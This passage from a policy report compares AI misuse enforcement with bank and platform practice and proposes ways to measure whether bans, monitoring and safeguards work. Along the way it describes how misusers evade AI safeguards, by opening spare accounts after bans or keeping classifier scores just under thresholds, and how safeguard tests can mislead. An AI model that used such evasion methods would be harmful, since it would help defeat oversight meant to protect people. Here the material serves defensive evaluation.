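Nobody at the bank may tell the people involved that it has reported them. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report, but failing to file a required one may be an offence. Banks therefore have good reason to report when in doubt. A duty to report violent threats creates the same danger, as noted earlier.

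Banks have struggled to work out how much the secrecy rule lets them tell a customer. Regulators answered on 2 September 2026 in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). A bank must keep the existence of a report secret, but not the facts behind it. It may tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, and discuss the dates, amounts and people involved, even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report exists.

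AI companies could likewise keep an investigation secret but tell a banned user which rule they broke. However, the statement permits but does not require banks to explain themselves.

FinCEN (2025) also reduced some of the paperwork by clarifying that banks needn't carry out a separate review of a customer after each report, or record why they decided not to file one. That makes sense for routine alerts, which are numerous and mostly concern money, but it would be a bad model for violent threats, where a record may be the only way to find out later why nobody called the police. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising reporting thresholds and taking account of how long a bank has known the customer.

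### Sharing names with legal protection

US banks can warn one another about suspects under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects registered institutions from liability for sharing. The section was written to address money laundering and terrorism, but on 12 June 2026 the U.S. Treasury confirmed that it also covers suspected fraud. Banks can exchange surveillance footage, network addresses and warning signs such as a new payee followed by a large transfer.

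Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains that suspicion of fraud is enough for the protection to apply, that banks can share information in real time, and that section 314(b) doesn't restrict which personal details they share. The recipient doesn't need any connection to the suspect. Banks can't share suspicious activity reports, but they can share raw alerts from their monitoring systems.

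Fast sharing could have helped the second bank stop Tom's scammer from moving on to another victim. But most raw alerts may be wrong, as the earlier arithmetic about first flags showed, and the receiving bank may not know how often the sender's system makes mistakes. Any similar legal protection for AI companies should depend on the labels and corrections recommended earlier.

*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to write it into law to give banks firmer protection. *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* (Berkovic) puts participation in the sharing program at roughly 6,100 of the more than 324,000 institutions that file reports under the same law, or about 2%. Participants probably handle a much larger share of payments if the largest banks are among them.

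### How a business gets off the terminated-merchant list

Card networks also share names of businesses. Suppose a bank ends its card-payment contract with a bicycle shop because it confuses the owner with a fraudster of the same name. According to the fraud-prevention company Kount, the bank must add the shop to MATCH, Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, within five days. Other banks check the list before they accept a new business, so the shop may be unable to take cards at all.

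The entry lasts five years. PayPros Worldwide's *What is the MATCH list* gives three grounds for disputing it: the bank used the wrong reason code, confused one business with another, or ended the contract for something that didn't meet Mastercard's criteria. The owner should therefore ask the bank for the reason code, then send it a registration certificate and tax number that show the mistake. If the bank agrees, it asks Mastercard to remove the entry.

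If the bank refuses, the owner has few options. The payments company Luqra warns that these disputes are difficult to resolve without a lawyer. One exception is a listing for poor card-data security. Designerly's *How to Get off the MATCH List (And Avoid Being Blacklisted Again)* explains that the business can then apply for removal on its own if it has fixed the problem, has a certificate from an approved examiner and can't get the bank to help.

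MATCH gives each entry a reason code and an expiry date, two of the safeguards suggested earlier for shared identifiers. Its weakness is that the bank that made a mistaken entry also controls whether it gets corrected. An AI industry list would need someone independent to hear complaints, and five years would be far too long to keep an entry that no person had confirmed.

### Closing the wrong account

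The closest thing in banking to a mistaken AI ban is a wrongly closed account. Suppose an American student sells a used car, and the buyer pays with stolen money. The bank decides that the student is a money mule, someone who moves stolen money for criminals, and closes the account. Rent payments bounce, and the student has no account to receive wages. This is worse than losing access to a chatbot, except perhaps for a developer whose product depends on one.

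The student keeps some rights after the bank closes the account. Callaway (2025), in *ABA Regulatory Policy and Compliance Inbox*, points out that the bank must still investigate disputed transfers, and must provide provisional credit if it can't resolve a claim within 10 business days. But a closure isn't one of the errors that trigger those rules. The student could get a decision about a missing $40 within weeks, while the law sets no comparable deadline for reviewing the closure.

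New federal rules in 2026 stopped three bank regulators from pressing banks to drop customers over their politics, religion or lawful but unpopular business. The rules limit the regulators, so they wouldn't help a student whose bank closed their account because of an honest mistake about fraud. Banks should treat a disputed closure at least as seriously as a disputed transfer, by giving the customer a reason, setting a deadline and having a second person review the case.

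### What AI companies can borrow

The table compares typical practice. The platform column reflects the Digital Services Act where it applies, and practice elsewhere varies more.

| | AI companies | Online platforms | Payment teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often a category, rarely the passage | Reasons for a restriction | UK banks must explain a delay; US banks may explain a closure but not reveal a report |
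| Proof of identity | Mainly for trusted access and age checks | Rarely needed to post | Needed to open an account and confirm risky payments |
| Review | Automated checks, with people reading some cases | Automated checks and moderators | Automated scores, with analysts for doubtful cases |
| Appeal | A form or email, usually with no fixed deadline | Internal complaint, then an outside body | Fixed deadlines for disputed payments, but not for closures |
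| Outside report | Child abuse material by law; most threats by choice | Child abuse material by law; some threats too | Suspicious transactions by law, in secret |
| Sharing | Mostly methods and weaknesses, few names | Hashes, links and some account details | Names and account details, with legal protection in the US |

Graded friction, meaning small obstacles before large ones, transfers well to AI. AI companies already delay replies and offer weaker models, and the false-decline example shows why such steps should replace most outright blocks. But the confirmation has to be different. Rosa can settle most questions about a stolen card by proving that she made the payment, whereas Marta would have to show the hospital's permission as well as her identity.

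Deadlines need even less adapting. A bank can investigate a disputed card payment in 10 business days even though it often has to get records from other companies, and an AI company usually has the whole conversation on its own servers.

Outcome labels are harder for AI companies to copy. They can record reviewers' decisions and successful appeals and use both to retrain their checks, but these labels mostly cover requests that a check has already flagged. Rosa could tell her bank that the $300 payment wasn't hers, but a company attacked with AI-written malware may never find out which model wrote it, so the model's provider could count the conversation that produced the malware as harmless for years.

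AI companies can't remedy the gravest misuse with a refund, as banks can with fraud. A bank can decide that some fraud is cheaper to repay than to prevent, and eventually see from its accounts whether it was right. An AI company can refund a wrongly banned user's subscription, but it can't reverse a poisoning or take back a fake nude picture that has spread through a school. It therefore has good reason to withhold dangerous answers on weaker evidence than a bank would need to decline a payment.

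## How can a company tell whether its response works?

An AI company has no record of losses like a bank's, so it mostly publishes what it can count, such as bans and appeals. Those figures show how much enforcement it did, but not whether fewer people got dangerous help or how many innocent users lost access.

### Accuracy and effect

The accuracy of a check and the effect of the response are separate questions. A check could correctly identify every malware writer, but banning them would prevent nothing if each opened a new account minutes later. A much less accurate check might do some good if a flag only delays the reply by ten seconds, since that barely inconveniences innocent users and may deter someone acting on impulse.

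*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats monitoring mainly as a way to detect and escalate problems, so any reduction in risk has to come from what the company does next. The paper also warns that monitoring signals can degrade as models and users change. A response that works now may therefore fail months later, even if nobody changes it.

To measure the effect, a company needs at least seven figures.

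| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to action | Hours from the first harmful request to the block or ban | It leaves out misuse that nobody found |
| Harm completed before action | Harmful answers the person had already received, grouped by severity | One answer may matter more than fifty others |
| Repeat offending | Share of people who break the rules again within 90 days of regaining access, on any account | It also falls when people learn to avoid the check |
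| Displacement | Misuse that moves to other accounts, products or companies | The company sees only its own services |
| Wrongful actions | Share of enforcement actions that an audit finds were wrong | Auditors make mistakes too |
| Appeal delay | Days from the appeal to restored access | It leaves out people who never appeal |
| Legitimate work lost | Tasks that innocent users abandoned or finished late | People who leave quietly don't report it |

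A company should measure time to action from a person's first harmful request. If it starts the clock at the first flag, a check that misses someone's first ten harmful requests will look as fast as one that catches the first. The company should also publish its slowest cases. If it stops 99 people within an hour and the hundredth after two months, the median is under an hour, but the hundredth person may have done most of the damage.

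### How bans can rise while safety doesn't

Suppose 1,000 attackers use a model in two successive months, and in the second month they start opening spare accounts.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accounts used by each | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful answers per account before the ban | 10 | 2 |
| Total bans | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total harmful answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |

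The company bans five times as many accounts and stops each one much sooner, but the attackers get exactly as much help as before. Both figures improve only because the company counts accounts instead of people. It would notice the problem if it linked accounts run by the same people, though some of those links would be wrong.

Anthropic publishes no measure of how well its responses to misuse work, so the eightfold rise in its bans in early 2026 doesn't show whether attackers got more help or less.

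### Five ways to test a response

A company can hire testers to pose as misusers and follow what happens from the first flag to the appeal. The reviewers shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers, but a few managers must, so that nobody calls the police about an invented threat. Some testers should play innocent users who, like Marta, have genuine authorisation, to show how long the company takes to clear them. An exercise like this can show that warnings go unread or that a ban takes four days, but not how common real misuse is or whether real offenders would give up as easily as paid testers.

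A company can also estimate the effect of a new response by replaying past cases, which costs less than testing the response on current users. Suppose a company is considering suspending accounts after the second flag instead of the fifth. It takes 500 confirmed cases and finds that the users received 3,000 harmful answers between those two flags. Suspending the accounts earlier could have prevented at most those 3,000 answers, because some of the users would have opened new accounts. The company also has to replay innocent accounts to see how many of them reached a second flag. Past records can't show how anyone would have reacted to a different response, and the company can't replay conversations it has deleted.

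To measure how people react to a notice or suspension, a company needs a randomized trial. It randomly assigns each flagged person one of two notices, or one of two suspension lengths, and then compares what the two groups do. The Roblox experiments described earlier worked this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat offending from 20% to 18%, a company needs about 6,000 people in each group. OpenAI could run a trial that large in some categories, but Priya's tutoring company never could.

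When a random trial isn't possible, a company can compare users who scored just above and just below the threshold at which its system acts. If a check fires at 0.80, users who scored 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but only the second group gets the response. This comparison works only near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about the response's effect on users who scored 0.99. It also fails if attackers can keep their scores just under the threshold, because the users on either side would then differ.

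The last design uses disagreement among reviewers. Suppose the company assigns cases at random, and a strict reviewer bans 60% of users while a lenient one bans 40%. Later, 30% of the strict reviewer's users offend again, compared with 34% of the lenient reviewer's. For every 100 users, the strict reviewer's 20 extra bans prevented 4 from offending again, or about one for every five extra bans. This estimate covers only the borderline users on whom the two reviewers disagree. It also assumes that the strict reviewer would ban everyone the lenient one would, and that the reviewers don't differ in other ways that affect repeat offending, such as how clearly they explain their decisions.

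A company can also learn whether its response works from differences in how quickly it acts. Some research on Reddit has used chance variation in how long human moderators take to act. An AI company could do the same with its review queue, provided that some users waited longer because staff were busy and not because their cases looked less serious.

### What happened when Facebook deleted comments

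*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) tested the threshold comparison on 412 million comments that 1.3 million adults in the United States posted on Facebook between June and August 2022.

Facebook's classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above one threshold, and deleted it and warned the author if it scored above a higher one. Authors with a recent violation also could not post for a day.

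The score didn't fully determine which comments were deleted, because users could report a comment below the threshold and other systems could leave up one above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and that later violations fall from 0.23 to 0.17 per person. A deletion then reduces later violations by 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 per person.

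The table shows the estimated effects of deletion, with 95% confidence intervals for violations. A violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Group and period | Change in violations | Change in comments |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0, not significant |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | −9.8, not significant |
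| Threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 |

First-time offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first week. Relative to those averages, deletion cut violations by about half and comments by about a third, so people wrote less and also broke the rules less often when they did write. After four weeks there was no clear effect on how much they wrote, but the reduction in violations remained. Most of that reduction seems to have come in the first week, although the two periods aren't exactly comparable because fewer users had a full four weeks of data.

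In short threads, people other than the deleted comment's author also committed 0.88 fewer violations per thread. Longer threads showed no clear effect. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on any group, which suggests that a response has to be noticeable to change what people do. But Facebook hid comments at a lower score than it deleted them, so the researchers couldn't compare the two responses on similar comments.

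This is good evidence that automated enforcement can change behaviour. It may understate the effect of deletion, because most of the comments just below that threshold were candidates for hiding rather than left untouched. The main weakness is that the outcome depends on Facebook's own enforcement. An author who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would look like someone who had stopped making them. One of the three researchers, Cheng, also worked at Meta.

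An AI company that copies the design should judge later behaviour with a different check, or have people read a sample. It should not expect a benefit like the one in short threads, because a private chat has no other participants to influence.

### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

Facebook could watch what millions of people did next. When someone asks an AI system for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, an AI company can't wait for enough cases to compare, so it has to estimate the risk in advance.

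*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The one in the paper concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer starts by measuring how much time these novices lose to the safeguards.

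1. Experts write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need.
2. Paid testers try to get useful answers. The developer records how many each tester gets for the hours they spend, and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. The developer doesn't actually ban the testers, because constant bans would interrupt their search for weaknesses. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score.
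4. A separate team measures how long a banned person would need to get a new account, which sets the size of that penalty. Experts adjust for illegal methods the team can't try.
5. The developer combines the results into an estimate of how long a real misuser would need.

An "uplift model" then uses this time to estimate risk. The expected damage in a year is a × D × P, where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success and P is the average chance of success, given how long people are willing to keep trying. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the extra time. The novice's chance of success is the same after the longer period with safeguards as after the shorter one without them. The risk the AI adds is the expected damage with the safeguarded AI minus the expected damage with no AI.

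In an invented example, 80 people a year would give up after 4 weeks and 20 after 12 weeks. The safeguards, including bans, triple the time everything takes.

| | Chance of success, 4 weeks | Chance of success, 12 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |
| AI without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 3.6 |
| AI with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.4 |

The people who persist for 12 weeks get only as far as they would have in 4 weeks without safeguards, so their chance of success is 2%. The safeguarded model adds 0.2 successes a year, compared with 3.4 for the unguarded one.

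Suppose new accounts turn out to be easy to get, and the safeguards add only a fifth to the time. Someone who persists for 12 weeks now gets 10 weeks' worth of help. If the chances rise to 1.5% and 8%, the expected successes rise to 2.8, and the AI adds 2.6 a year instead of 0.2. The estimate is 13 times higher with the same classifiers because the company misjudged how well its bans work.

The result also depends on several other assumptions. The requests have to represent what real misusers would ask, and the testers have to be at least as good at getting round the safeguards as real novices are. The model treats attempts as independent, which is no longer true once one person publishes a method that everyone can use. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out anyone whom the AI encourages to try. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false,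 but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

To deal with shared methods, Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release and fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with example values, all the safeguards failed suddenly and the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a month would be fast enough in that case. It would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

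The model also does not account for the effect on innocent users. Banning everyone who mentioned a virus would lower a company's estimated risk, so a company should never publish this estimate without also reporting how often it wrongly acts against users.

The safety case builds on guidance from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and by whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence is good enough. It recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence. A second institute paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, adds that a company should base its thresholds for release and access on these measurements.

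Companies don't always keep measuring whether their safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company whose framework seemed to require safeguard tests only when the company drafted a report on the safeguards. The selection of attacks can also make a monitor's test results misleading, as the AI Security Institute described in a case study published in November 2026.

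### Auditing 1,000 bans

Wrongful bans are much easier to measure than prevented harm. A company can draw 1,000 bans at random, including those nobody appealed, and ask reviewers who took no part in the original decisions to judge them. If the reviewers find that 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%.

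For a company that made a million bans, that means between 11,000 and 29,000 wrong ones. The company in the earlier appeals example made as many bans and reversed only 1,000. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of bans, so a company with ten million bans doesn't need a bigger audit. To halve the margin, it would have to review four times as many cases.

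The auditors' own mistakes can distort the result. If they wrongly clear 1% of the 980 users who deserved their bans, they add about 10 correct bans to the 20 wrong ones and report an error rate of 3% instead of 2%. A second reviewer should check every ban that the first one calls wrong and some that the first one upholds.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem. If the company has already deleted the text for 100 of the 1,000 cases, and 20 of the other 900 are wrong, the sample's error rate could be from 2% to 12%. The company should publish the number of undecidable cases instead of quietly replacing them with others. Some mistakes also can't be found from the text. An auditor who read only Marta's eleven requests might uphold her ban, because the proof that it was a mistake was in the hospital's letter. For part of the sample, the company should write to the banned users and ask for their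 side.

Severe cases need a separate sample because a general one will usually include few or none of them. If 100 of the million bans concern planned attacks, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any. The company should review all 100. If it had 10,000 such cases, it could review a random 300, but even if it found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. It should report the results of the two samples separately, since a wrong decision about a planned attack may have sent police to someone's home.

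Finding misuse that the company missed is harder still. In the first example, only 100 of a million conversations were misuse, and the two checks missed 6 of them. If an auditor reads 1,000 of the conversations that the company took no action on and finds no misuse, that rules out only rates above about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million, which is 30 times the total misuse in the example. The auditor will learn more from conversations that scored just below the threshold, the earlier history of accounts the company later banned, and planted test cases.

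### What a company can't measure

Even a good audit covers only activity on the company's own systems. If someone switches to a rival's model or downloads an open one, they disappear from the company's figures, and the response looks as if it worked.

Many harms also never come to light. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that criminals often conceal fraud, and that reports don't always specify which model the criminals used or how well existing defences worked. Global totals are too uncertain to show the effect of a company preventing a billion dollars of cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which surveys 27 estimates, reports that published figures range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

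Ethics limits which experiments a company can run. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that leaving some users unmoderated at random would expose other people to harm, and that malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. No company should give working instructions for a weapon to a control group, or decide at random whether to report a credible threat. It can choose at random between responses that its staff consider equally acceptable, such as two wordings of a notice. If it has more routine cases than reviewers, it can also review them in random order, which treats nobody worse than an ordinary queue would and lets the company measure how much faster review helps.

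These limits apply beyond misuse checks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, found that evidence on how well most risk management measures work in practice "remains limited".

### Who checks the figures

A company that measures its own response also decides what counts as a violation, which cases to sample and which results to publish. It can look good without lying if it keeps choosing the more flattering of two reasonable definitions.

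Outsiders have little power to correct this in Britain. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the AI Security Institute can't force companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In October, the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop good practice and isn't seeking to impose requirements. A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation.

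Testing a model from outside wouldn't be enough, because most of the response happens in queues, logs and staff decisions. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* reviews the evidence for monitoring and access control. A related September 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues argues that embedded assessments can go deeper into risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. An embedded auditor could draw the random sample themselves, so the company couldn't leave out awkward cases. The auditor would need strict limits on which conversations they could read, and a contract that the company couldn't end because it disliked the findings.

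### What OpenAI's safety report should contain

OpenAI announced its Community Safety Report on 30 October 2026. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, and new ones will follow every six months. OpenAI promised to explain how it detects and responds to violence and other community safety issues, with anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but it didn't list any measures. Rijo points out that its promise to share "meaningful" findings leaves the company to decide what is meaningful.

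Anonymised examples would show readers how difficult the cases are. They can't show whether the safeguards work, since OpenAI will choose them. The report would need at least these figures:

- the number of chats ended and accounts paused over violence, with the share that an audit found were mistakes
- the share of paused users who returned to the same subject within a set period, including on linked accounts
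- the number of cases reviewers considered for referral, as well as the 200 or so they referred in the third quarter
- the time from the first serious message to human review, including the slowest cases
- the number of adults whom the age check wrongly treated as teenagers

Constantin reports that adults in that last group can confirm their age through Persona. Counting only those who do would miss adults who didn't bother or didn't want to share their documents, so OpenAI should estimate the error rate from a sample.

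OpenAI said in late October that the new safeguards would start to arrive within weeks, so the first edition of the report will have at most about two months of data on chats that ended automatically. OpenAI should publish that data as a baseline and not claim success. It could also compare chats that scored just above and just below the level at which ChatGPT ends a chat, to see whether people stop when a chat is ended or just start a new one.

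### Figures every company could publish

A short list that companies keep to is better than a long one they redesign each year. The entries below are invented.

| Figure, every six months | Example entry |
|---|---|
| People acted against, with accounts in brackets | 40,000 (65,000) |
| Time from first harmful request to action: median, and slowest tenth | 3 hours; over 9 days |
| Harmful answers received before action: median, and highest tenth | 2; over 30 |
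| Found misusing the service again within 90 days of regaining access | 18% |
| Wrong bans in a random audit | 2.0%, plus or minus 0.9 points; 40 of 1,000 undecidable |
| Time to decide an appeal: median, and slowest tenth | 4 days; over 15 days |
| Flagged requests that a sample found legitimate, and the share of those that got no full answer | 70%; 25% |
| Whole-process exercise, run by outsiders | 17 of 20 misusers stopped; 2 of 20 innocent testers banned |

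A company should split these figures by type of misuse where the numbers are large enough, because a total dominated by spam accounts would hide what happens to people asking about weapons. It can withhold details that would help attackers, such as which of the 20 testers got through and how. Displacement isn't in the table because no company can measure it alone. Several companies could ask an independent researcher to compare hashed identifiers of their banned users and publish only the overlap.

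When a company changes how it defines a figure, it should publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for one period. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether repeat offending fell from 18% to 12% because fewer people returned or because the company stopped counting linked accounts.
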